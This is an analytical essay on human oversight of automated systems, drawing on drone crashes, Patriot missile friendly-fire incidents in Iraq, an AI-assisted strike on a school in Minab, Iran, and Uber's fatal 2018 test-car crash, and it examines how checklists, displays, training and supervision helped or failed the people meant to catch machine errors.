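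The two men then shut down the ground transmitter to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, a stored route that the pilot expected to begin with a climb to 15,000 feet. But without an engine the drone could only glide. Pushing the lever forward might have restarted the engine while the link was working, but no command from the console could reach the aircraft once the transmitter was off. The drone had also switched off its satellite link to save battery power, which disabled its automatic ignition. The instructor arrived shortly after the shutdown and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. By then the aircraft was too low for the antenna to reach.

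Cutting the link would have been a reasonable response a few minutes earlier, while the engine was running. The autopilot was holding height, speed and heading, so the pilot had time to read five lines before responding to the frozen screen. A second, mobile control station had been running all night and could have been used to try to take over.

The pilot who set up the flight had also programmed the stored route with an initial altitude of 9,000 feet, while air traffic controllers expected the drone to stay at 15,000. The pilot reported the lost link at 03:40, about five minutes after it happened, and could not tell the controllers where the drone was. The controllers closed the airspace below 15,000 feet in case it flew through.

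#### Experience, supervision and design

The pilot had 3,571 flying hours but only 27 on the Predator B, over nine flights. His total included 519 hours on the Predator A, an earlier model whose console has no equivalent condition lever. He met CBP's standard, which required 200 hours on drones of any type. No simulator existed for the Predator B, and his training records listed five parts of the course as not done, including the two on handing over control on the ground and in the air.

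A US Air Force representative approved pilots for this work. The Air Force had not yet approved the pilot at the time of the crash, and ten days later it refused to do so because of the missing training. A CBP trainee had given him verbal permission to fly on condition that an instructor was physically present in the control station. The instructor recognised the mistake as soon as he saw it, and could probably have corrected it if he had been in the room two minutes earlier.

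The NTSB said the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist, together with the instructor's absence. It said the unresolved lockups, the manufacturer's inadequate maintenance procedures and CBP's inadequate supervision of the programme contributed to the crash. This was the board's first investigation of a drone accident. The NTSB (2007) then issued 22 recommendations on what its chairman, Mark Rosenker, called "a wide range of safety issues".

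The NTSB's finding on the checklist is correct, but the lever seems more to blame. People in a hurry forget steps, and on this console a single forgotten step stopped the engine. Suppose a pilot forgets the lever once in every 100 emergency switches. Over 16 switches, the chance of at least one engine shutdown is about 15%. A second person who catches nine out of ten such slips would reduce it to 1.6%. If the console could not take control until its levers matched the first console's settings, the chance would be close to zero, even with a hurried pilot working alone. This lock would need an override for when those settings are unreadable, but the pilot would still have to look at the lever.

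### Watchkeeper WK050 in Wales

The Watchkeeper, a British Army surveillance drone with a wingspan of about 11 metres, lands automatically. An official inquiry, quoted in the pilots' forum thread *Another Watchkeeper down*, found that its crews have "no way of taking control from the autopilot". Crews of the Hermes 450, the older drone on which the Watchkeeper is based, could switch to a manual mode and fly with a stick and throttle.

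On 13 June 2018 the Army was using drone WK050 to train an aircraft captain at West Wales Airport, near Aberporth. According to Forces News' *Military Drone Crashed Into A Tree In Wales, MOD Report Reveals*, the drone landed beyond its planned touchdown point, and its computer failed to register that it had landed. As it approached the end of the runway, the software abandoned the landing, powered up the engine and climbed away. The pilot cut the engine when the drone was 12 metres above the ground. It glided over a road and hit a tree 900 metres beyond where it should have landed. Pupils at a school less than a mile away were holding a sports day, according to the BBC's *MoD drone crashes in Aberporth field near Penparc school*.

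The Defence Safety Authority's *Annual Assurance Report April 2018 to March 2019* (2019) gives the official finding. The software had started the go-around (the climb back up for another attempt) four seconds before the crew intervened by aborting the landing manually and cutting the engine. The investigators confirmed the aircraft was fully serviceable and concluded that, if the crew had done nothing, it would have completed the go-around and could have tried to land again. Forces News reversed this conclusion, reporting that the drone would have recovered if the crew had taken control.

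#### Why the crew and the software disagreed

The investigators concluded that the crew had lost situational awareness, meaning they no longer had an accurate picture of what the aircraft was doing. The authority's summary does not describe what was on their screens. The Ministry of Defence (2019) released the inquiry report under freedom of information law but withheld some technical details to protect a contractor's commercial interests.

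The order of events suggests why the crew cut the engine. The software had not registered a landing, so it added power to climb before the drone ran out of runway. A crew who thought the drone had landed would have expected it to slow down, and could easily have mistaken a burst of power near the end of the runway for a fault. Cutting the engine would then be a natural response.

If the crew gave the abort and the engine cut as separate commands, the abort was harmless because the software was already aborting, and only the engine cut caused the crash. The crew had four seconds to notice the change, work out why it had happened and decide what to do. Bainbridge's warning that people solve problems badly under time pressure applies here, although the crew did not need to act.

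The best remedy is probably a display that signals a go-around as soon as it begins, in large letters and with a distinct sound, and shows the path the aircraft is about to fly. Even this might not work within four seconds unless crews had practised unexpected go-arounds in a simulator and learned to leave the engine alone while the aircraft climbs. The station could also require confirmation before it cuts the engine in flight.

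Crews sometimes need to end a flight quickly, but a confirmation step would add only a second or so, and in Wales cutting the engine didn't even keep the aircraft inside the airfield. The AAIB, which investigates civil air accidents in Britain, describes a test flight over Salisbury Plain in December 2025 in which a navigation fault took a drone outside its permitted area. The flight was deliberately ended only after a check that the drone was over safe ground, which also took time. The operating company then added a backup source of navigation and changed the display to alert the pilot clearly.

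#### Other Watchkeeper crashes

Another Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down, in southern England, in November 2015, shortly after its crew intervened. The Register's *Poor software design led to second £1m Army spy drone crash* (2016) reports that the drone twice failed to land before its two-man crew selected a function called "master override". The drone then hit the runway with its nose 35 degrees down. Both the crew's decision and, as the headline suggests, poor software design contributed to the crash.

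Two more Watchkeepers crashed into the sea in early 2017. Janes reports that when the inquiries into those crashes came out, Lieutenant General Richard Felton, the former head of the Defence Safety Authority, criticised the Ministry of Defence and the manufacturer, Thales. He said they did not fully understand how the Watchkeeper worked and had imposed "a disproportionate level of complexity" on the people flying it.

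These crashes complicate the argument for giving drone supervisors fewer controls, as the proposed US rule would. The Watchkeeper crews couldn't make small corrections, such as levelling the wings or adding a little power. Some of the commands they could still use when they distrusted the software were drastic.

### A botched correction and a false override

| | Nogales, 2006 | Wales, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
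| Who was meant to check | The pilot, a second person at the other console and an instructor in the room | The crew in the ground control station |
| What they could see | A frozen console, then an engine-out warning and an alarm tone shared by all faults | An aircraft that landed long and then powered up; the exact displays are not public |
| How long they had | Two minutes between the engine-out warning and the loss of the link | Four seconds between the start of the go-around and their intervention |
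| What they did | Switched consoles with the lever at "stop", then cut the link | Aborted the landing and cut the engine |
| What the aircraft would probably have done without them | Continued on autopilot or flown its stored route | Climbed and made another approach |

Only the crew in Wales made a false override in the strict sense, because they overturned a correct action by the machine. The pilot near Nogales made a sound decision to switch consoles, since his had failed and the checklist allowed the switch, but he carried it out wrongly and then misread the result.

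The error-rate formula would count the Nogales crash as an error the overseer failed to correct. This understates the harm the intervention did, because the frozen screen alone would probably not have brought the aircraft down. An operating company therefore needs to know how often justified interventions go wrong, as well as the catch rate and the false override rate. Telling pilots to intervene less would not have fixed the lever at Nogales. The crew in the other crash misunderstood a go-around, so a better checklist for switching consoles would not have helped them.

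Both crews could have done better if their displays had explained the aircraft's behaviour. Near Nogales, the pilot could see that the drone was descending, but he needed the message "fuel valve closed, move lever forward". In Wales, the crew needed to know that the burst of power was deliberate.

### What accident statistics count

Lost awareness was central to the crash in Wales, but it appears to be a rare cause of drone accidents. In a study cited in the review *Human Factors, Competencies, and System Interaction in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Systems*, Joslin attributed 13 of 274 accidents and incidents in a Federal Aviation Administration database (4.7%) to lost situational awareness, most often involving navigation. Other analyses in the review found that skill errors and the conditions that lead to unsafe acts were the most frequent contributors.

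Most of those analyses used the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System or something similar. This system sorts causes into four levels: the unsafe act, the conditions that made it likely, the supervision, and the organisation. Unsafe acts include skill errors (such as forgetting a step), poor decisions, misperceptions and deliberate rule-breaking.

The Nogales crash fits almost every category. Forgetting the lever was a skill error, and flying without the required instructor broke a rule. The pilot had also lost awareness, because he didn't know why the aircraft was descending. The lever's double function and the shared alarm tone were conditions that made the mistake likely. The instructor's absence was a failure of supervision, and the organisations involved had let a pilot with unfinished training fly from consoles that kept freezing. If a database allows only one cause per accident,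 the person filling in the form has to choose one of these categories. If it allows several, the crash can count towards all of them, and the percentages can add up to more than 100. Joslin's 4.7% therefore can't be compared with the share of skill errors in a study that counted causes differently.

The results also depend on how thoroughly the investigators looked. The NTSB spent 18 months on the Nogales crash and examined training records, maintenance and contracts. A short report on a small commercial drone may contain little beyond the pilot's own account, and if it doesn't mention management, reviewers can't identify a management failure from it. This may partly explain why the review found limited evidence of organisational causes in civilian accidents. It could also be because many civilian pilots work alone, with hardly any organisation above them.

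The choice of category matters because it suggests a remedy. A company that records Nogales as a skill error will probably give its pilots more training or try to select better ones, although this pilot was already a qualified flight instructor. If it records a design fault, it will change the lever. The Defence Safety Authority reports that investigators routinely attribute surprising mistakes by experienced people to a failure to follow procedure, and that the usual responses, including retraining and closer supervision, work less well with such people. It suspects that complacency is to blame, but that too describes the person's state of mind and would not by itself lead anyone to examine the controls.

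Even a perfect classification would not show how often overseers do harm. By August 2020 the Watchkeeper fleet had flown more than 3,000 hours and lost five aircraft, or around 150 per 100,000 hours, compared with 4.0 for the US Air Force's MQ-9 drones in 2015. Many of the Watchkeeper flights were for trials or training, and five crashes are too few for a precise rate, but the gap is very large. At least two of the five crashes followed an intervention by the crew during a landing. To judge whether Watchkeeper crews should have intervened less, the Army would also need to count the landings they saved by intervening and the unnecessary interventions that did no damage. Accident databases include neither, so the Army would have to get these numbers from its ground stations' recordings.

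## Patriot missile crews and the human decision to fire

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the computers of the US Army's Patriot air defence system mistook two friendly aircraft for enemy missiles, and the crews failed to stop the system. Patriot missiles shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. The drones near Nogales and in Wales, by contrast, crashed because people intervened.

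The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, reviewed how Patriot had performed. Patriot's mission in Iraq was to shoot down tactical ballistic missiles, the short-range missiles that Iraq fired at troops and bases. Patriot crews had no orders to attack aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's signal.

A Patriot unit, called a battery, has a radar, several launchers and a truck-mounted control station where two soldiers work at screens. A battalion command post coordinates several batteries.

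### How Patriot chose its targets

The computer classified each object on the radar by its flight path and other characteristics, including whether it answered an electronic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on friendly aircraft answers this query automatically. For a ballistic missile, the computer also projected the launch and impact points. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that Patriot units left six Iraqi missiles alone because of where they were going to land. The other threats went into a queue, with the most urgent first.

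The crew's next step depended on the operating mode. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that in semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises it, so the operator is in the loop. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, which puts the operator on the loop. Operators can also abort a missile in flight.

John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. He traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile, and people would have accepted large risks to stop it. Patriot watches lower, more crowded airspace, where mistakes are much more likely. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it cannot reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. The automatic mode also gave operators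 few chances to influence a decision before the system fired.

When Patriot entered service in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to manage each step of an interception, and in the 1991 Gulf War crews switched to automatic to fire at Iraqi Scuds. The Army came home confident in the system, then staffed it with less experienced crews and gave them less training.

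### The Tornado

According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait at 02:48 local time, the second of a pair. It had just begun its descent when a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their station sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew had about 60 seconds to decide whether to fire, and they fired.

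The symbol was wrong because the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered those from all over the world, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The inquiry thought the criteria should have matched the weapons Iraq was known to have. The aircraft's IFF equipment also had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. Ground crew had tested the equipment before the flight and found it working.

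The battery could query the encrypted form of IFF but had not loaded the codes for a simpler form that all coalition aircraft used. The inquiry counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, but loading them would have made no difference if a power failure had disabled the aircraft's whole IFF transponder.

The crew had little other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they reached their battalion by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry believed that a fuller picture of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF. Waiting would probably have helped too, because the computer would have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had spent little time on false alarms. Testers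 already knew that Patriot could misclassify aircraft as anti-radiation missiles. According to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, nobody corrected the problem or included it in operator training.

US Central Command concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense". It found no negligence and disciplined nobody, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). That seems fair to the crew, because most of the eight contributory factors in the British inquiry, including the classification criteria and the planning of aircraft routes, were outside their control.

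### The F/A-18

After a Patriot shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley reports that they put the launchers on standby but left the control stations in automatic mode. The system could then choose a target but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two F/A-18s were flying over central Iraq on their way back to their aircraft carrier. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) relays Central Command's findings that one battery reported a missile and the battalion command post accepted the report. Seconds later a battery nearer the front also detected a missile and concluded that it was heading for the battery or the unit the battery was protecting. Each report made the other crews more confident.

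A second radar's report should have raised the crews' confidence much less than it did. When Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, interference between their pulses can create a false ballistic missile track. If two radars each produced a false track one time in 100 for unrelated reasons, both would do so at once only one time in 10,000. But if interference between them creates the track, the second report adds almost nothing to the first.

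Accounts of the launch differ. Central Command said that the command post ordered it. Hawley says that the tactical director there ordered "Bring your launchers to ready" and meant only to prepare, but either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*, agrees with Hawley on this point, and if they are right, nobody decided to fire at the F/A-18. Riggs, a Texas television reporter, had accompanied the battalion earlier in the war but relied on unnamed sources for the shootdown. He adds that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which makes the events very hard to reconstruct.

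By pressing a tab on the display, the crew could have seen whether the object was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the missiles launched before anyone checked. The missiles had their own seekers, and Hawley thinks one of them searched for the non-existent ballistic missile and found the F/A-18 instead. The screens then showed the target as destroyed, and Riggs describes the crews as euphoric until they learned what they had hit.

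About 100 miles to the south, another battery's screen showed the second F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. That crew also had an order to launch, but it had more time. Its officers waited, examined the flight data and held their fire.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for not aborting the missiles in flight. Hawley considers this hindsight, because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Central Command announced that no disciplinary action was warranted.

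### When a veto is not control

In 2004 the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the Army was asking for something people do badly. To veto a wrong engagement, an operator has to notice that something is odd, know enough about the system to doubt it, and find the evidence before the missile launches. If the operator fails at any one of these, the machine's decision stands. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system".

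A crew's chance of catching a false target is the product of its chances of success at each step. Suppose a crew doubts half of the false targets, can establish that half of those are false, and does so in time for 40% of the ones it can identify. It would then catch only 10% of all false targets. Doubling the time available might raise that to 20%, but the crew would still miss four out of five.

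Hawley had warned the Army about most of this in an unpublished paper in 1992. He faults the Army for training crews with "rote drills" instead of difficult cases, which left them as poor as the software at handling unusual situations. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, blames "undisciplined automation", the habit of automating whatever can be automated. Bainbridge had described this habit in factories twenty years before the war.

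Hawley isn't sure that training would be enough. He writes that he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work, and that it is unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. *Machine Failing* goes further, arguing that more experienced crews probably wouldn't have reduced the risk much, since they too would have had little time and poor information. It puts more blame on how the Army and Raytheon, the manufacturer, developed the software. They waited until the end, when it was too late to change the basic design, to test whether operators could do their part.

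The case of the battery that held its fire suggests that time was the main constraint, although its officers also needed the skill to check the data and the nerve to delay an order. Others also refused to trust the screen. According to Riggs, Patriot radars showed hundreds of false missile tracks during the war. The day after the shootdown, the battery involved saw fifteen missiles at once and had permission to fire, but did not. If there were 200 false tracks and two ended in shootdowns, 99% did not. Human judgment doesn't account for all of those, because some tracks vanished or never met the conditions for firing. Even so, Hawley's phrase seems too strong for the crews as a whole, although it fits the two that fired much better.

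### The missiles were real

The best argument for trusting the system is that Iraq was firing missiles at the people Patriot protected. On 20 March a Patriot battery shot down the first of them over Kuwait, where it threatened 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters. A soldier in the control station told Riggs that he had wondered at first whether it was real. If the crew had waited to be sure, the missile might have landed. The Defense Science Board counted nine engagements of Iraqi missiles, of which eight were certain successes and one was a probable success.

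Two of Patriot's 11 engagements (18%) hit friendly aircraft. In an Army report, Hawley called this rate unacceptable. *Machine Failing* puts the rate at 25%, or three of 12 engagements, because it includes an incident in which a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the jet.

A classifier that is nearly always right can still produce such a rate. Coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights during the war, more than 4,000 for every Iraqi missile Patriot engaged. The table shows what a crew would face if the computer correctly identified all nine missiles but misclassified some flights as missiles.

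| Flights mistaken for missiles | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 2% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 69% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 96% |

Suppose the rate is 1 in 1,000, a missile that gets through kills 20 people and each aircraft carries two. Firing at every alarm would kill 82 airmen, while never firing would lead to 180 deaths on the ground. On those numbers, a crew that could not tell real missiles from false alarms should always fire. But a crew that could recognise 90% of the false alarms, without rejecting any real missile, would reduce the deaths to about eight. The danger from real missiles therefore justifies firing quickly, but it is also very valuable to help crews recognise false alarms by showing the object's speed beside its symbol instead of behind a tab.

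Hawley accepts that some attacks require near-complete automation. If many missiles arrive at once, operators who insist on checking each one will be overwhelmed. Too much caution also proved risky during the war. After the second shootdown, the Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for crews to ask permission, so the order practically took Patriot out of the war. Iraq happened to fire no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

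### More control for the operator

The Defense Science Board wanted operators to have more say in what a battery did, with new software, displays and training to support them. The loss of an Iranian airliner in 1988, shot down by the US cruiser Vincennes with 290 people on board, all of whom died, shows why displays matter. *Machine Failing* recounts that the ship's Aegis combat system supplied accurate altitudes showing that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, like an attacking fighter. They had four minutes to decide, far longer than the Patriot crew in Kuwait had.

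The Aegis display did not show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments and work out the change in their heads, on paper or with a calculator. An engineer who had served on warships in Vietnam had argued unsuccessfully in the 1970s for an indicator that would show it. Leaving the decision to people did not help when they misread the evidence.

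After 2003 the Army added checks before a Patriot launch and taught trainees to question the computer's classifications. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* also lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and better identification software. In *Controlling armed robots*, Hawley noted that the Army was slowly backing away from the fully automatic mode. But by 2017 it had not made training much longer, and it still moved operators to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes continued in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

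In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how knowledge of AI affects trust in its advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to identify military aircraft. Participants could change their answers after receiving advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and how competent the adviser sounded also affected people's responses.

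If knowledge causes this pattern, a short course could be the worst preparation for an operator, because it would teach them to trust the system without giving them enough experience to doubt it. Patriot training before the war seems to have been rather like that. However, the researchers measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it, so those who knew more may have differed in other ways. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey, and were not under threat of attack.

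### Meaningful human control and appropriate judgement

Campaigners and many governments want a rule requiring meaningful human control over weapons. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, suggest that such control requires people to make informed, conscious decisions to use a weapon, with enough information about the target, the weapon and the situation to know that the attack is lawful. They also suggest that the designers must have tested the weapon and the armed forces must have trained its operators to control it.

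The crew that shot down the Tornado made a conscious decision, but with poor information and without practice at recognising false alarms. If Hawley is right, nobody consciously decided to fire in the F/A-18 case. Both batteries had soldiers at the controls, so a rule that only required someone to be present would have made no difference. Hawley reports that US air defence systems had long operated under a vague requirement for "positive human control", and that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the station satisfied it.

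The Pentagon uses a different standard. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States told other governments in 2018 that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible because no single level of judgement suits every situation. A commander might exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch on an automatic defence, without approving each shot.

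This makes sense for a battery facing thirty missiles at once, but it means the directive alone does not guarantee anyone a chance to stop a particular mistake. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before the armed forces develop or field them, but the directive exempts supervised systems that defend bases against sudden or massed attacks, provided they target objects and not people. Patriot's automatic mode fits that description closely. The directive's design requirements are more useful here. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls readily, and the system must give clear feedback on its status. A command post where an officer could forget that the batteries were in automatic mode would have had trouble meeting these requirements.

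Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. The draft text from these talks refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the two standards without settling how much control is enough. The talks work by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Their mandate called for a report to the treaty's review conference in November 2026. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations, and the Secretary-General had asked for a binding treaty by 2026. No treaty yet requires either standard. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, but the Act exempts military ones.

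### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Vedomosti's *в США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports more than 150 deaths, including those of 123 children. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime.

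The US military was using Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that uses AI to help find and select targets. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, reports that Maven had recommended the school as a target. Bloomberg's sources, officials involved in an unpublished Pentagon review, blamed old intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and too much trust in AI. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, adds staff cuts and says the AI was doing work that used to take analysts hours. That headline goes further than the findings, which name AI as one cause among several. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) also mentions ignored warnings.

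Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, September 2026, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*). This could be true even if Maven recommended the school, because software that works as designed will still produce bad targets from outdated information. Maven reportedly ran Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but he did not know whether Claude had played any part in this one (The Next Web, June 2026, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*).

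The Pentagon opened its investigation into the Iran school strike in March and interviewed service members involved. The military delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to a CNN report cited in the Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. On 13 July, members of Congress called on the Pentagon to release its findings (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to Newsweek.

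The public therefore knows very little about the human check. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but his statement doesn't establish who approved the target, whether the screen showed how old the images were, or whether that person had newer ones. Someone who checks a recommendation against the old images that produced it is likely to agree with it, much as the second Patriot battery agreed with the first.

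The Pentagon also hasn't said how long the check took. Newsweek reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If one team had approved them all that day, it would have had about 86 seconds for each. Ten teams would have had about 14 minutes per target, and a hundred teams well over two hours. Planners may also have approved many targets weeks earlier, in which case the pace of the strikes is a poor guide to the time spent checking.

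A Patriot crew has about a minute to decide whether to fire because a missile is coming. A building doesn't move, so any hurry in Minab came from the pace of the campaign. The military could have required a recent image before anyone approved a strike on a fixed target, and could have made the approval expire if the image grew too old.

It would also help to know how many of Maven's other recommendations people rejected. If they rejected hundreds, the check may have usually worked but failed to catch the school. If they rejected hardly any, either the recommendations were very good or approval had become a formality, and investigators would need to re-examine a sample of approved targets to find out which.

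## Driverless cars: the safety driver and the remote assistant

Driverless car companies have people check the cars in two main ways. A safety driver sits behind the wheel, watches the road continuously and takes over if the software makes a mistake. A remote assistant works in an office, perhaps in another country, and answers questions the software cannot settle itself. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, a safety driver was looking down when her car hit a woman crossing the road. In Austin, Texas, in January 2026, a car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus, then drove past it after a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

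### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit Elaine Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide, lit road about 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The car was one of the modified Volvo SUVs that Uber was testing on fixed routes. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's recordings.

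The car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 350 feet away. That left plenty of time to stop, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Straight along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
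| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Straight along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where she had been, so it could not calculate that she was moving sideways. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along the lane, and that an unknown object would stay where it was. Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company's drivers routinely met jaywalkers and trained for them. The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds before impact she had walked into the planned path.

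#### Why the car did not brake

Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking. It called this pause "action suppression" and added it because false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the software checked the hazard and looked for another path. The safety driver was expected to take over, but the car made no sound to alert the driver that the pause had begun. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

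The recorded speeds imply that the car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the pause began. Stopping in that distance would have required braking at about 8.4 metres per second squared. The software's limit was 7, but the police calculated that the car could brake at 9 on that road. Braking at the software's limit would have reduced the impact speed to about 17 mph if the brakes had reached that level instantly. The software also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the car would have hit her at about 30 mph. Either speed would have given her a better chance of surviving.

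The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving software was in control. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so its results are a best case. However, a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle also found that a standard car would stop in time or slow down greatly.

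#### What the safety driver was doing

The safety driver had driven the route 73 times with the software in control, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times. Her phone streamed a television show for the whole trip. While the car was moving, she looked down towards where she had put the phone 34% of the time. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted about five. She turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg and braked 0.7 seconds afterwards. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed no activity.

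The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. The estimate seems cautious because it allows the full 2.1 seconds the car needed to stop, and a car braking to a stop covers only half the distance it would cover in that time at constant speed. The driver could therefore very probably have prevented the death by watching the road.

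#### How Uber supervised its drivers

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road from the driver's seat while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to the driver. This change let Uber run more cars. The NTSB concluded that it also removed a second observer, who could also have reminded the driver of her duties.

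If two people each looked away 34% of the time, at random, both would be looking away at once about 12% of the time. A second person could have helped more than this, because few people would watch television beside a colleague whose job is to monitor the car, or less, because the colleague had to look at the laptop.

Uber already had a camera pointing at the driver, but its supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 drivers using phones. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. More drivers were probably using phones, since supervisors usually checked only after someone reported a colleague. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this driver's recordings, and Uber had rewarded her for good performance in the last quarter of 2017. Watching even a few minutes of a trip like this one would have revealed the problem.

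The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road and monitor the software as the probable cause, much as it had put the pilot's missed checklist first after the drone crash near Nogales. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

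When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it made several changes that did not depend on finding more conscientious drivers. It again put two people in each car, and a new camera system alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Uber also kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second pause. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a newer version of the software recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

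### The moral crumple zone

Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019 an Arizona county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser charge, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

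The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that a human operator can similarly absorb moral and legal responsibility, protecting the technology and the company behind it. Her examples included the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public discussion focused more on the operators' mistakes than on the systems that had confused them.

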